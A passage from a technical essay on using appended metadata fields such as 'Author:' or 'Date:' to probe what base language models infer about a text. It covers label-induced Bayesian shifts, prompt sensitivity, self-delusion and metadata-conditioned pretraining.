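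A researcher can also compare two ways of saying the same thing. *Chronologic* cites an 1888 medical textbook that calls the contraction of the heart the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model generates "primary driver". Both phrases use words that existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. If a model gives the older wording more probability after one document than after another, it probably assumes an earlier date for the first document.

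The baseline matters here as well, because models trained on modern text favor modern wording even when the prompt states an earlier date. *Chronologic* tested this with fill-in questions that came with a description such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". The base version of Qwen 3.5 35B gave the highest probability to the real historical answer only 12.6% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the talkie base model. Language models had written many of the wrong answers, which may have made those answers unusually probable for other modern models.

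Another method is to have the model continue a text and a separate classifier date the continuation. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) took passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o, a chat model, the date of the text and asked it to continue in the same style. They also had GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, continue the passages. The classifier was a version of the language model RoBERTa that they had trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to predict publication dates.

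The classifier's dates for the real passages and for GPT-1914's continuations both peaked in the early twentieth century, while its dates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. Underwood and colleagues compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the real passages was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.310 for GPT-4o. With twenty examples instead of one, GPT-4o's divergence rose to 0.350. In a later test, chat models added remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" in up to 20% of their answers, which no writer in 1914 would have had reason to say.

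GPT-4o could have filled in a date field for these passages by copying the date from the prompt. The classifier measured how much the date affected the prose. But a model can write a modern-sounding continuation without assuming that the document is modern. It may have had the right date but been unable to write in the style, or post-training may have given it a fixed style. The method is better suited to base models, whose samples at temperature 1 follow their predictions directly.

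Even then, the classifier's date needs interpretation. *Chronologic* repeated the test with a better classifier and a wider range of periods. GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too late on average, while those of GPT-6 Astra, a much newer chat model, were only four years too late. The talkie base model was 30 years too late, although its training data contained no text from after 1930. *Chronologic* suggests that talkie leans towards the later decades of its training data because book publication increased over the period, so those decades probably supply more of the text. This is the effect of a prior, and it appears in the prose even though the prompt has no date field.

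The classifier is also imprecise for single passages. *Chronologic* divides the period from 1680 to 2040 into 36 decades, and the classifier gives each a probability. On real texts from 1831 to 1930, the error for one passage was 16.7 years, by a measure that also penalizes vague predictions. Averaging over many continuations of the same document reduces random error, but not errors that all the continuations share, such as those caused by an unusual subject. A researcher should therefore also run the classifier on the original document. If it dates the document to 1913 and the continuations to 2005, the continuations haven't kept to the period. If it dates both to 1940, the subject may be skewing the classifier's estimates.

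A good imitation can mislead the classifier, just as a historical novel can mislead a model filling in a dateline. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on about two thousand passages from 1905 to 1914, and the classifier's dates for its continuations were almost the same as for the real passages, with a divergence of 0.002. They then fine-tuned the same model on questions with period answers and showed experts one real answer beside three by AI models. The experts picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. They could often see a difference in the texts' claims about the world, which the classifier had probably never needed to learn because it was trained only to predict dates.

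## How the added field changes the model's inference

A researcher who adds "- comment by" to a text usually wants to know what the model assumed before the label was there, but the label is also part of the model's input. News sites almost never print "- comment by" under an article, so the label is strong evidence that the text is a comment. The name the model fills in reflects that evidence as well as the text.

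Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let x be the text, f the label in its exact wording, and m a kind of document, such as a news article or a forum comment. After the text and the label, an accurate model gives each kind of document the probability

P(m | x, f) ∝ P(f | x, m) × P(m | x)

The researcher wants the last factor, the probability of m given the text alone. The factor before it measures how often this label comes next in documents of kind m that open with this text.

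Suppose a text is 70% likely to be a news article and 30% likely to be a forum comment, and "- comment by" follows 20% of such comments and 0.1% of such articles. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for a comment and 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for an article. Adding "- comment by" therefore raises the probability of a comment from 30% to 0.06 / 0.0607, or about 99%.

The 99% is correct for documents in which this label follows this text, but it is the wrong answer to the researcher's question. A real model's estimate may also shift less if the model underuses the evidence, as the models that Imran and colleagues tested did. The label provides 5.3 nats of evidence, and a model that gave it half weight would raise the probability of a comment to 86%.

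The model's probability for the label itself shows how large the effect could be. Since P(f | x, m) can't exceed 1,

P(m | x, f) ≤ P(m | x) / P(f | x)

In the example, the label has a total probability of 6.07% after the text, so it can't make any kind of document more than 16.5 times as probable as before. A label with a probability of 90% could make one at most 1.11 times as probable, so the safest label is one the model was likely to write anyway. A low probability doesn't prove that the label changed anything, since a label can be equally rare in every kind of document.

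Comparing two texts under the same label removes much of the label's effect if the comparison uses log odds. For example, a second text might be 90% likely to be a comment before the label is added. With the label, the probabilities for the two texts are 98.8% and 99.9%, which look almost the same. But their log odds differ by 3.0 nats both before and after the label, because it adds the same 5.3 nats to each. This works only if the label favors comments equally strongly after both texts.

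LessWrong commenters dominated the answers in janus's test, but it is hard to tell how much this was due to the label rather than the content. The word "comment" probably made the model less likely to name people who write articles or books but rarely comment anywhere. The label can't be the whole explanation, because Gwern's template, with a supplied date and an "Author:" field, also produced his name.

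### Wording and punctuation

Labels with the same meaning can belong to different kinds of documents. "By" suits a newspaper, "Posted by" suits a forum, and "author = {" suits a scientific paper's reference file. Each label has its own value of P(f | x, m), so replacing one with another can change the model's answer. The model then lacks what *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* calls paraphrase invariance, which is giving the same answer to any two queries with the same meaning.

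Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimated how much of the variation in the next token's raw score came from the prompt template and how much from the question. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and ran them on eleven small models, with up to four billion parameters, including the base models Pythia and GPT-2. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

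This analysis probably overstates the template's effect on the answers. A template that raises every token's raw score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it would still count as a large effect.

Liu and Chu also compared edits by how far each moved the model's internal state. Typing errors moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals or punctuation marks, and then synonyms. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Reordering a template's words had a larger effect than replacing one of them. How far the internal state moves limits how much the probabilities can change but doesn't determine how much they do, so these results are only a rough guide to which variations of a label are risky.

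Changing a single character in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters, such as commas and hash signs, as the separator between the solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18 to 29 percentage points for three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On a set of commonsense questions, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (40 points) than for the eight-billion-parameter one (29 points).

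GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 79% with "@" between examples to 33% with "?". These were the extremes of 30 attempts, and the standard deviation was only 8.8 points, so most separators made much less difference. All the models tested were instruction-tuned, and the separators came between examples, whereas the risk in a metadata probe is at the join between the text and the field. A line break was one of the best separators overall, and most real documents also have one before a signature or date.

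### Before or after the text

An appended label also marks the end of the text, which is misleading if the text is an excerpt. Suppose "Author:" is equally common at the end of comments and articles, but 25% of comments end after the first paragraph and only 5% of articles do. If the researcher pastes in the first paragraph of an article and adds the label, the odds that the text is a comment increase fivefold. In the earlier example, they would rise from 3:7 to 15:7, and the probability of a comment would rise from 30% to 68%. Using whole documents avoids this error.

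A field above the text doesn't mark an ending, but the model has to fill it in before reading the text. Training also gives a model different practice with bylines above a text than with signatures below it. The difference was sharper in the experiments in *Beyond URLs* (2025), where models had to predict metadata only when it came after the document. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* makes the more general point that a model trained from left to right doesn't explicitly learn the probabilities for the opposite order. Moving a label from the bottom to the top can therefore change both what kind of document the model assumes and how well it uses the label.

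### Information from other fields

Many templates contain several fields, and the values in earlier fields become evidence for later ones. "Date: 1895" before "Author:" makes every living writer very unlikely. A URL can supply even more evidence. *MAPLE* (2026) lists country-code domains, regional domains and the news outlet's identity among the things a URL field encodes. If a template gives an article's URL before its author, the model's answer may mostly show who writes for that outlet.

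A researcher might put in an arbitrary date just to make the template look realistic, and expect it to have no effect on the author. An experiment on survey answers suggests that this is optimistic. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, showed five models ten survey answers from an anonymous person and had them forecast the person's answers to other questions. The people came from surveys in six countries. Lyu and colleagues compared four versions of each prompt:

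| Version | Country field | Statement about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| No field | none | none |
| Unexplained | random country | no information on how it relates to the person |
| Disclosed as random | the same random country | every country was equally likely, whoever the person was |
| True | the survey country | the country where the survey took place |

When the prompt showed a random country without explanation, the forecasts moved towards that country's typical answers by 0.214, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the country's answers and the six-country average. If half of all respondents would sign a petition but 80% in the displayed country would, a movement of this size adds about six percentage points to the forecast. When the prompt disclosed that the country was random, the movement was again 0.214, with a difference between the two conditions of 0.0003 (95%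 confidence interval from −0.016 to 0.017). With the disclosure, the movement ranged from 0.09 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.36 for Gemini-3.6-Flash.

Only the version with the disclosure shows a clear mistake, because a model could reasonably take an unexplained country to be the real one. On average, the disclosed random country raised the forecasting error by only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 2, which wasn't distinguishable from zero, while the true country lowered it by 0.040. Lyu and colleagues chose the seven questions because knowing the country helps predict the answers, so the effect may be weaker on other questions.

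All five were commercial instruction-following models, not base models. A base model may be no better at ignoring an arbitrary field, since real documents rarely contain fields with random values and so give it little training in ignoring them. It would also have to infer what kind of document includes a sentence about choosing a country at random. Until someone tests this, it is safer to leave arbitrary values out of a template.

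### Missing fields

The presence of a field can mislead a model, whatever the field's value. *Taking LLMs Seriously* gives the example of training data in which most texts with author labels are academic papers. Naming an author could then make the model write in an academic style, even if that author doesn't write that way. By the essay's standard, naming an author should produce only text that the author might have written.

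Leaving a field out also changes the model's inference. Suppose a text is equally likely to be an academic paper or a blog post, and 90% of such papers but only 10% of such posts have an author field in the header. The text is then 90% likely to be a paper if the header has an author field, even before the model reads the name, and 90% likely to be a blog post if the header has a title and a date but no author. A researcher who omits the author to keep the prompt neutral therefore shifts the model toward a blog post as much as including the field would shift it toward a paper.

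The same applies at the end of a text. If "Date:" comes straight after the last sentence, the document probably has no signature there, which is normal for a press release but less usual for a letter. Adding every possible field doesn't solve the problem either. Few pages print an author, a date, a URL, a publication and a full citation one below the other, and those that do are often library records or entries in a dataset.

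### When the model's own text becomes evidence

Some researchers let a base model continue a text before adding the field. The model's input then includes its own sentences along with the original ones, with nothing to mark which are which.

In the earlier example, the text is 30% likely to be a forum comment. The model has about a 3% chance of continuing it with "as someone said upthread", a phrase that would come next in 10% of such comments and 0.1% of such articles. If it does, the probability of a comment rises to 98%, even though there is no new evidence about the original text. If it writes something else, the probability falls slightly, to 28%. The average over all continuations is still 30%, but a researcher who looks at only one will see either 98% or 28%.

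*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error self-delusion. Its example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model doesn't have that knowledge, so it can only choose at random. But it then treats its choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is one in two.

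The correct calculation leaves out the evidence from the model's own choice. For a metadata probe, with y as the added text, the two cases are:

- The researcher found y in the document: P(m | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, m) × P(m | x)
- The model generated y: P(m | x, do(y)) = P(m | x)

The notation do(y) means someone inserted y without knowing m, so y carries no information about m. Ortega and colleagues point out that calculating with do(y) requires knowing what caused what, which a list of tokens doesn't include. A researcher can get the same result by placing the field directly after the original text.

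The first formula is sometimes the right one, because the model's next sentence depends on everything in the prompt, including its own earlier sentences. A field at the end of a continuation can therefore show what kind of document the model is now writing, but it is a mistake to treat that answer as what the model inferred from the original text. The difference is smaller for long and distinctive texts. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion has less effect when the observations already reveal the hidden variable, as they would if a text made its author obvious.

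Averaging over many continuations should recover the original 30%, but only if the model's predictions don't drift on average as it reads its own output. In the coin-toss tests by Falck and colleagues, most models passed when they generated 25 tosses after observing 50, but failures were more common when they generated 100. Short continuations are probably safer for a metadata probe too.

Drift can also occur when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an instruction-tuned Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with its previous answers in the prompt. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but the settled answers were worse. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% when the model answered each question once.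 The instruction to keep answering may be part of the cause. When the list began with five answers from separate runs, accuracy returned to 78%. Generating a list of author guesses in one prompt is therefore a poor substitute for sampling each guess separately from the original prompt.

A model's answer to one question can affect its answer to a different one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this on 22 models, three of them base models, with 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the first answer and measured how the second changed when the first was "Yes" instead of "No". Changing that single token shifted the second answer in every model. Suppressing one direction in the network's internal activity removed at least 83% of the effect, so much of it doesn't depend on the particular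 question. A prompt in which the model fills in "Author:" and then "Date:" has the same structure, and a bad guess at the author could affect the date.

Mistakes can build up in this way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models, including larger ones, made more errors after reading their own earlier errors. Having a model discuss the evidence before it names an author may not help. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues found that when chat models reasoned about forecasts and matters of opinion, their confidence tended to move further toward their initial view. A Bayesian reasoner's initial view wouldn't predict which way its confidence would move.

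Janus also reported that GPT-4-base is sensitive to incoherent prompts, as one would expect of a good predictor. If a label doesn't suit the text, or a continuation contradicts an earlier paragraph, the document is less likely to be an ordinary article or comment and more likely to be a badly copied page, a test prompt or machine-written text. Janus has also suggested that a model could use truesight on its own output and so notice that a language model is writing. These are one user's observations, without measurements, but they are a reason to check that the text and the field could plausibly belong to the same document.

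### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to add the field to a copy of the prompt, read the answer and discard the copy. The main text then continues without the label or the answer. If each field has its own copy, a wrong author can't affect the date the model fills in. Copies made at several points in a continuation also show how the model's assumptions about the document change as it writes.

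The added field still affects the answer on a side branch. In the first example, the probability of a comment there would still be 99%. Separate branches also lose the connection between fields. If the text was written either by one person in 1990 or by another in 2020, separate author and date branches will show both names and both years, but not which name goes with which year.

Trying several templates shows how much the label affects the answer, but a simple average of the answers can mislead. Suppose "Reporting by" follows 20% of the articles and 0.1% of the comments in the first example. The probability of a comment is then 0.2% after this label and 98.8% after "- comment by". The average is about 50%, and it would be close to 50% for many other texts too.

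It is better to weight each answer by the probability of its label after the text, which is 6.07% for "- comment by" and 14.03% for "Reporting by":

(0.0607 × 98.8% + 0.1403 × 0.2%) / (0.0607 + 0.1403) ≈ 30%

The weighted average recovers the original 30% only because the two labels together are as common after comments as after articles. If "Reporting by" followed just 2% of the articles, the weighted average would be 80%. The same weighting works for names, as long as the set of labels isn't more common after one kind of document than another.

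Shuffling the fields helps to show whether one affects another. In similar checks on parts of their data, Lyu and colleagues found that reversing the answer options moved an average of 12% of the probability from some answers to others, and changing the other questions in the prompt moved 11.7%. Some of this was noise, because repeating an identical prompt moved 4.1%. A researcher who uses a commercial interface should measure this noise before attributing a change to the order. Three fields have only six possible orders, but five have 120, and some of those hardly occur in real documents. If the answer changes under a very unusual order, the layout's strangeness may be the reason.

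An empty-field control separates the effect of having a field from the effect of its value. For example, a researcher can compare the authors a model predicts when the prompt has no date field, a blank "Date:" line, or a line with an actual date. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a blank field, so they couldn't tell how much of the benefit of giving the true country came from the country itself rather than from the presence or wording of the field. But a blank line is no more neutral than "N/A", since it may suggest a web page that lost its date when a program extracted the text.

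None of these controls removes the effect completely, so a report should include the spread of answers across templates. The gap between the highest and lowest answers tends to grow with the number of templates, so the report should also give that number and the standard deviation. Choosing the templates in advance prevents the researcher from keeping only those that gave the expected name. Even then, the templates may agree closely only because they share a bias. For example, "- comment by", "Posted by" and "Reply from" could all raise the model's probability that a text is a comment from 30% to nearly 100%.

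## What changes when a model is trained with labelled metadata

An ordinary base model treats a line such as "Date:" like any other text, and different documents use such lines in different ways. Developers can make the line's meaning more certain by attaching the same labelled fields to every training document. This doesn't necessarily make the model better at filling in the fields, because its training can include millions of labelled web addresses without ever requiring it to predict an address from a text.

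### Grover and its five fields

Grover, a model of news articles, was trained with labelled metadata. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it to study how well a machine could write and detect fake news (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). They split each article into five fields (domain, date, authors, headline and body), each with its own start and end tokens. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data were 120 GB of articles from 5,000 news sites.

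If the fields always appear in that order, with the authors before the body, the model is never trained to predict the authors from the body. To infer the authors from the body, a researcher would have to calculate the body's probability given every possible list of authors. Training on every order of the fields would solve this, but five fields have 120 possible orders.

Zellers and colleagues instead split each article's fields at random into two sets, kept the standard order within each set, and trained the model to predict the first set and then the second. This gives only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. The model learns to predict the article's authors from its body when the body is in the first set and the authors are in the second, and learns to write a body for given authors when the two are swapped.

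They also dropped each field 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could work with incomplete information. Random dropping also helps by making a missing field weaker evidence. In the earlier example of papers and blog posts, a header without an author was 90% likely to belong to a blog post, and dropping 10% of author fields at random would reduce this to 83%.

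To fill in a field, the user gives Grover the known fields, adds the start token of the missing one, and samples until the end token appears. For the authors field, this start token is a metadata probe that always means the same thing. It also reveals much less about the kind of document than "- comment by" does, because a random split in Grover's training decided whether the authors came after the body.

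Grover can also score a text with the source placed before it. With all the metadata before the article body, the body's perplexity was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than with none, and the largest model reached 8.7. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a fall from 9.3 to 8.7 lowers the loss by about 0.067 nats per token, or 33 nats over 500 tokens. Much of that gain probably comes from the headline, which reveals the topic, so the result doesn't show how much an author's name helps.

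### Predicting the metadata or only reading it

Most recent methods put the metadata before the text. Developers can choose whether to count the metadata tokens in the loss. If they don't, the model still gets the metadata as input, but training doesn't make it better at predicting those tokens.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, describe a 196-billion-parameter model whose training used both versions. Each example began with a readable string M, which gave the type of content, the language, the domain and the source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss covered the string and the text x:

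loss = −log P(M) − log P(x | M)

After that, they dropped the first term, reasoning that the model had already learned to use the metadata and that training could now focus on the text.

Neither version teaches the model to infer a source from a text, because M always comes first. The first term teaches the model the prior, and the second teaches it the likelihood. Bayes' rule could combine the two into P(M | x), but nothing in this training makes the network do that when a researcher puts the label at the end. The position of the metadata and the choice of loss therefore determine which kind of probe suits a model:

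| Position in training | Metadata in the loss? | What the model practises | Probe with direct practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the text | No | Predicting a text from its source | Source-first scoring |
| Before the text | Yes | The same, and how common each source is | Source-first scoring |
| After the text | Yes | Predicting the source from the text | Trailing field |
| Either, at random (Grover) | Yes | Both directions | Both |

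A model from the first row may still fill in a trailing "URL:" sensibly by relying on the addresses it saw in ordinary web pages, as any base model does.

MeCo, the method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, belongs in the first row. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document. The loss covers only the document, because early tests showed that learning to predict the URL slightly hurt performance on other tasks. The last 10% of training is a "cooldown" on documents without URLs. When the prompts had no URL, a model with no cooldown averaged 50.3% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7%, which an ordinary model reached only with 50% more training data.

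The average was also 56.7% when the researchers replaced every domain with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". So the benefit seems to come from learning which documents share a source, and little of it from the names. A model trained on these strings could know a lot about how a newspaper writes without linking that to the newspaper's name. Anyone judging the model by a trailing field would then badly underestimate what it knows.

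MeCo also made models more responsive to a URL in the prompt. On commonsense questions without solved examples, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% with the URL of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org. This is encouraging for source-first scoring, which needs a header that changes the model's predictions. However, invented URLs such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so the words in a URL can have an effect even if the model has never seen a page from that site.

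Supplying the source also removes the need to guess it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a few sentences that sound like Reddit can raise the model's posterior for Reddit and push it into writing like Reddit. If the model receives the source as an input, its predictions no longer depend on that posterior. But a metadata probe is meant to measure it, and once a researcher labels a text as Wikipedia, the continuation no longer shows which source the model would have assumed. The model in *Steerable by Design* can either receive its condition as an input or predict it from the text. However, its conditions are semantic features taken from a neural network's internal activations, and these are harder to interpret than an author or a date.

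### Metadata before and after the text compared

*Beyond URLs* compares placing metadata before a document with placing it after. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, putting the metadata between two special markers and leaving it out 10% of the time. They excluded the metadata from the loss when it came before the document but included it when it came after, so in that case the model had to learn to predict it.

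Metadata saved training data whether it was placed in front of a document or at the end. An ordinary model needed 100 billion tokens to reach a certain average score on nine tasks. A model with a full URL or a detailed quality score in front needed 60 billion. The best models with metadata at the end needed 80 billion, using either a detailed description of topic and format or a rough quality score. These savings correspond to small differences in final scores, from 46.7% for the ordinary model to 47.3% for the best model with metadata at the end and 47.7% with URLs in front.

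One of the models could fill in its field well, which is the more important result for a probe. Its training documents ended with a quality score from about 25 to 50, which a separate program had computed from the text. When the researchers gave the model a document followed by the score's opening marker, it predicted the score with high accuracy. Authorship is harder to predict because, unlike the score, it doesn't depend only on the text. If two people write nearly identical paragraphs, no amount of training will enable a model to tell which of them wrote a given one.

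The model trained on the detailed scores did less well on the nine tasks than the one trained on rough scores of 3, 4 or 5. A classifier using its internal states also identified a document's topic less accurately. The researchers suspect that the model specialized too much in predicting quality. A developer who wants a model that fills in metadata well may therefore have to accept slightly worse results on other tasks.

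They also tested whether the models' internal states contained information about authorship, by training a small classifier to name the writer of a Guardian article from a model's internal state at the 100th token. The test used 2,157 articles by 13 writers. Accuracy was lowest for the ordinary model and highest for models trained with URLs or detailed topic and format descriptions. URLs helped whether they came before or after the training text, so a model can represent style better even if it has never had to predict a URL.

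The test was easy, with only 13 candidates, and the classifier was right every time in the later layers. The researchers compared the models at a middle layer because they expected it to preserve the signal without being too specialized. The result shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can identify the writer from the network's activity, and the model itself might still fill in the wrong name after "Author:".

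Training loss fell unusually fast when documents began with their full URLs. The researchers attribute this to copying, since the end of a URL often repeats words from the title. If source-first scoring uses the full URL, an article may score well simply because the URL contains words from it, such as "metadata" or "election". Using only the domain avoids this.

### Why labels can make a source harder to infer

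If a label is always available, training rewards the model less for inferring the label's information from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found signs of this in an artificial language. They generated sequences from context-free grammars, whose rules replace a symbol with two or three others, level by level, until only the final symbols remain. Each of five levels had two possible sets of rules, giving 32 grammars, and five labels recorded which set was used at each level.

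Higuchi and colleagues trained one model without labels. For the others, half the training sequences began with the first one, three or five labels, and the other half began with neutral filler. They excluded the labels from the loss and used none in the main tests. They then trained simple classifiers to recover the five choices from each model's internal states.

After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but they did much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens the gap had mostly closed. The models' own writing showed a similar pattern. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sequence and counted how often it produced a grammatical whole:

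| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Their explanation divides the task into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and labels j:

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

Labelled sequences train the model on the first factor, continuing a text when its labels are given. Only unlabelled sequences require the second factor, inferring the labels from the text. A model trained with labels therefore gets better at continuing the text but worse at inferring the labels. A long prompt makes the labels easy to infer, so this weakness matters less and the improvement in continuations becomes visible. The table supports this for one and three labels, but with all five, the model never did clearly better than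 the one trained without labels.

The prediction losses are harder to explain. A model that couldn't identify the grammar should predict the next token less well, but without labels at test time all the models had almost the same loss. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that an improvement in one factor offsets a decline in the other. But the losses also matched at individual positions, such as position five, where the loss was 0.8867 without labels in training and 0.8866 with five labels. It would be surprising if two opposite effects cancelled so exactly. The models trained with labels may have used information about the grammar in a form that the simple classifiers couldn't detect, but that wouldn't explain why their continuations were so often ungrammatical.

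The result is still a reason to be careful about using a model like MeCo's to find the source of a short comment. MeCo supplies the URL in nine-tenths of training, so even less of it requires the model to guess. The cooldown may restore the ability, since it comes last and contains no URLs. Longer texts are less of a concern, because the models trained with URLs did better than the ordinary one on the Guardian test, which used the first 100 tokens of each article. The result doesn't apply to Grover or to models trained with metadata at the end, because they have to predict the labels.

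### Separating the data from the question

The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* proposes a more thorough change. A base model learns to turn a context into a completion. The essay would train a model on three parts instead:

[data], [query] → [answer]

The model might be given an article as the data and "infer the date" as the query. The query isn't part of the article, so asking for a date no longer suggests that the article is the kind that prints one. If the training labels come from outside the document, the answer can also differ from the printed value. For a reprint, the label could give the year of writing even if the page shows a later one.

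Reversing each training example gives the other direction, with the date as the data, "infer the text" as the query, and the article as the answer. A separate "prior" query would teach the model how common texts are in general, and there could be similar queries for authors and dates. Bayes' rule then gives a second estimate of the date:

p_rev(date | text) = p(text | date) × p(date) / p(text)

The essay suggests penalizing the model when this estimate differs from its direct answer, p_dir. The measure would be something like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

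penalty = Σ p_dir(date | text) × log [p_dir(date | text) / p_rev(date | text)]

Suppose the model's direct answer is 60% for 1990 and 40% for 2020, while the reversed calculation gives 90% and 10%. The penalty is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. Training would reduce it by moving the two estimates closer together. That could correct the weakness Imran and colleagues found, where trailing answers moved too little.

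A model could avoid the penalty with estimates that agree but are both wrong, so it would still need to train on texts with known dates. The exact calculation also takes as much compute as source-first scoring, and according to the essay, developers would have to approximate it.

A request for a news article from 2030 specifies both a type of publication and a year, so reversing single queries is not enough. How news articles read and how texts from a given year read don't together determine how news articles from that year read. The essay therefore proposes training on many combinations of known and unknown labels, much as Grover was trained with its five fields. It also suggests inferring missing labels during training, so that the model doesn't draw conclusions from which labels are present.

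Another suggestion is to have the model repeatedly estimate the topic as it writes and feed each estimate back in, which would show when it settles on a topic. The essay warns that the model might not rely on these estimates. If the text is about cake and the label is "machines", the model could change the subject or keep writing about cake. If it ignored the label, the label would be no better a guide to its assumptions than a date field copied from the prompt.

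A commenter on the essay objected that some texts can't identify their labels. Given the date January 10, 2026, a model could work out the day of the week and the phase of the moon, "Saturday, Last Quarter", but nobody could recover the date from those words. The essay describes a mismatch between predicting text from labels and predicting labels from text as a failure of honesty, but the commenter didn't see this case as one.

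The objection is correct if reversing a query means getting the original date back, but it doesn't apply to the penalty, which compares probabilities. A last-quarter moon falls on a Saturday about once every 207 days, or about 35 times in 20 years. If all dates in that period were equally likely beforehand, a coherent model would give each of the 35 a probability of about 3%, in both directions. The penalty would then be zero, even though a single date sampled from the model would be wrong 34 times out of 35.

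### Asking about dates that haven't happened yet

Researchers could also use date labels to study what a model expects of the future. *MAPLE* found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where news text came from, and suggests adding publication dates, which would help a model answer "Who is the president?" for the right period. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a commenter had already proposed labelling every training text with its source and true publication date. A story from 1985 that opens in 2034 would be labelled 1985, so the model wouldn't mistake it for news from the future.

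The commenter suggested using such a model to measure the probability of the headline "France enters war!" under the labels "New York Times" and "2040", and then changing the year. This is source-first scoring with future dates as the candidates. The absolute probability means little because it is the chance of this exact headline among all those the newspaper could print. A log probability of −23 is about one in ten billion, but the chance of a war could be far higher.

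Comparing years is more informative, but it needs a control. Suppose the war headline scores −24.0 nats with a 2030 date and −23.0 with a 2040 date, while an unrelated headline about French pensions scores −20.0 and −19.6. The war headline gained 1.0 nat, of which 0.4 may reflect a general change in the probabilities the model gives headlines. The remaining 0.6 nats would make the war headline about 1.8 times as probable in 2040 as in 2030. That ratio reflects the change in the chance of war only if the newspaper would be equally likely to use those words in either year.

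The proposal assumes that the model treats the New York Times as a fairly accurate record of events, and that it can extend what it learned from past labels to a year for which it has seen no documents. *Taking LLMs Seriously* concedes that a model asked for news from 2030 might still draw on science fiction, even with well-labelled data. Van Adrichem and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Their fine-tuned model could repeat a new year from its prompt while still using verb tenses as if the present were near the end of its training data. A 2040 label might similarly change the dates in an article without updating the model's picture of the world from the early 2020s.

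The same commenter described a way to estimate how publishing a text would affect the future. The model would write a textbook on fusion power, for example, and developers would label it as published in 2023, train the model on it for one small step, and score the war headline again. But a training step changes many predictions, and a book that often mentions France could make any headline about France more probable. The developers would have to repeat the step with other textbooks to find out how much of the change came from the book's predicted effect on the world.

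## How to check the probe on documents of known origin

A researcher can test a trailing field by running it on documents whose author, date or source is known. The test shows how often the model's answer is right and whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

If a researcher invents a prompt, such as the opening of a report from a laboratory that doesn't exist, and adds "Author:", the only correct name is the researcher's own, which is seldom the answer the probe is meant to find. The only other standard is the answer an ideal predictor with the same training data would give, which nobody can calculate for web text. Good results on real documents therefore support a reading of the invented prompt only as far as the prompt resembles those documents.

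Calibration is also an average over a collection. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition of calibration depends on the set of questions. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its top answer on each of 10,000 documents, and is right on 90% of the 9,900 ordinary ones but only 10% of the 100 strange ones. It is right 89.2% of the time overall, so the test shows almost no miscalibration, but the strange documents may be the ones most like an invented prompt. It helps to test on real texts that are odd in the same way, such as parodies, abandoned drafts and prompts that people have posted online.

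### Choosing and preparing the documents

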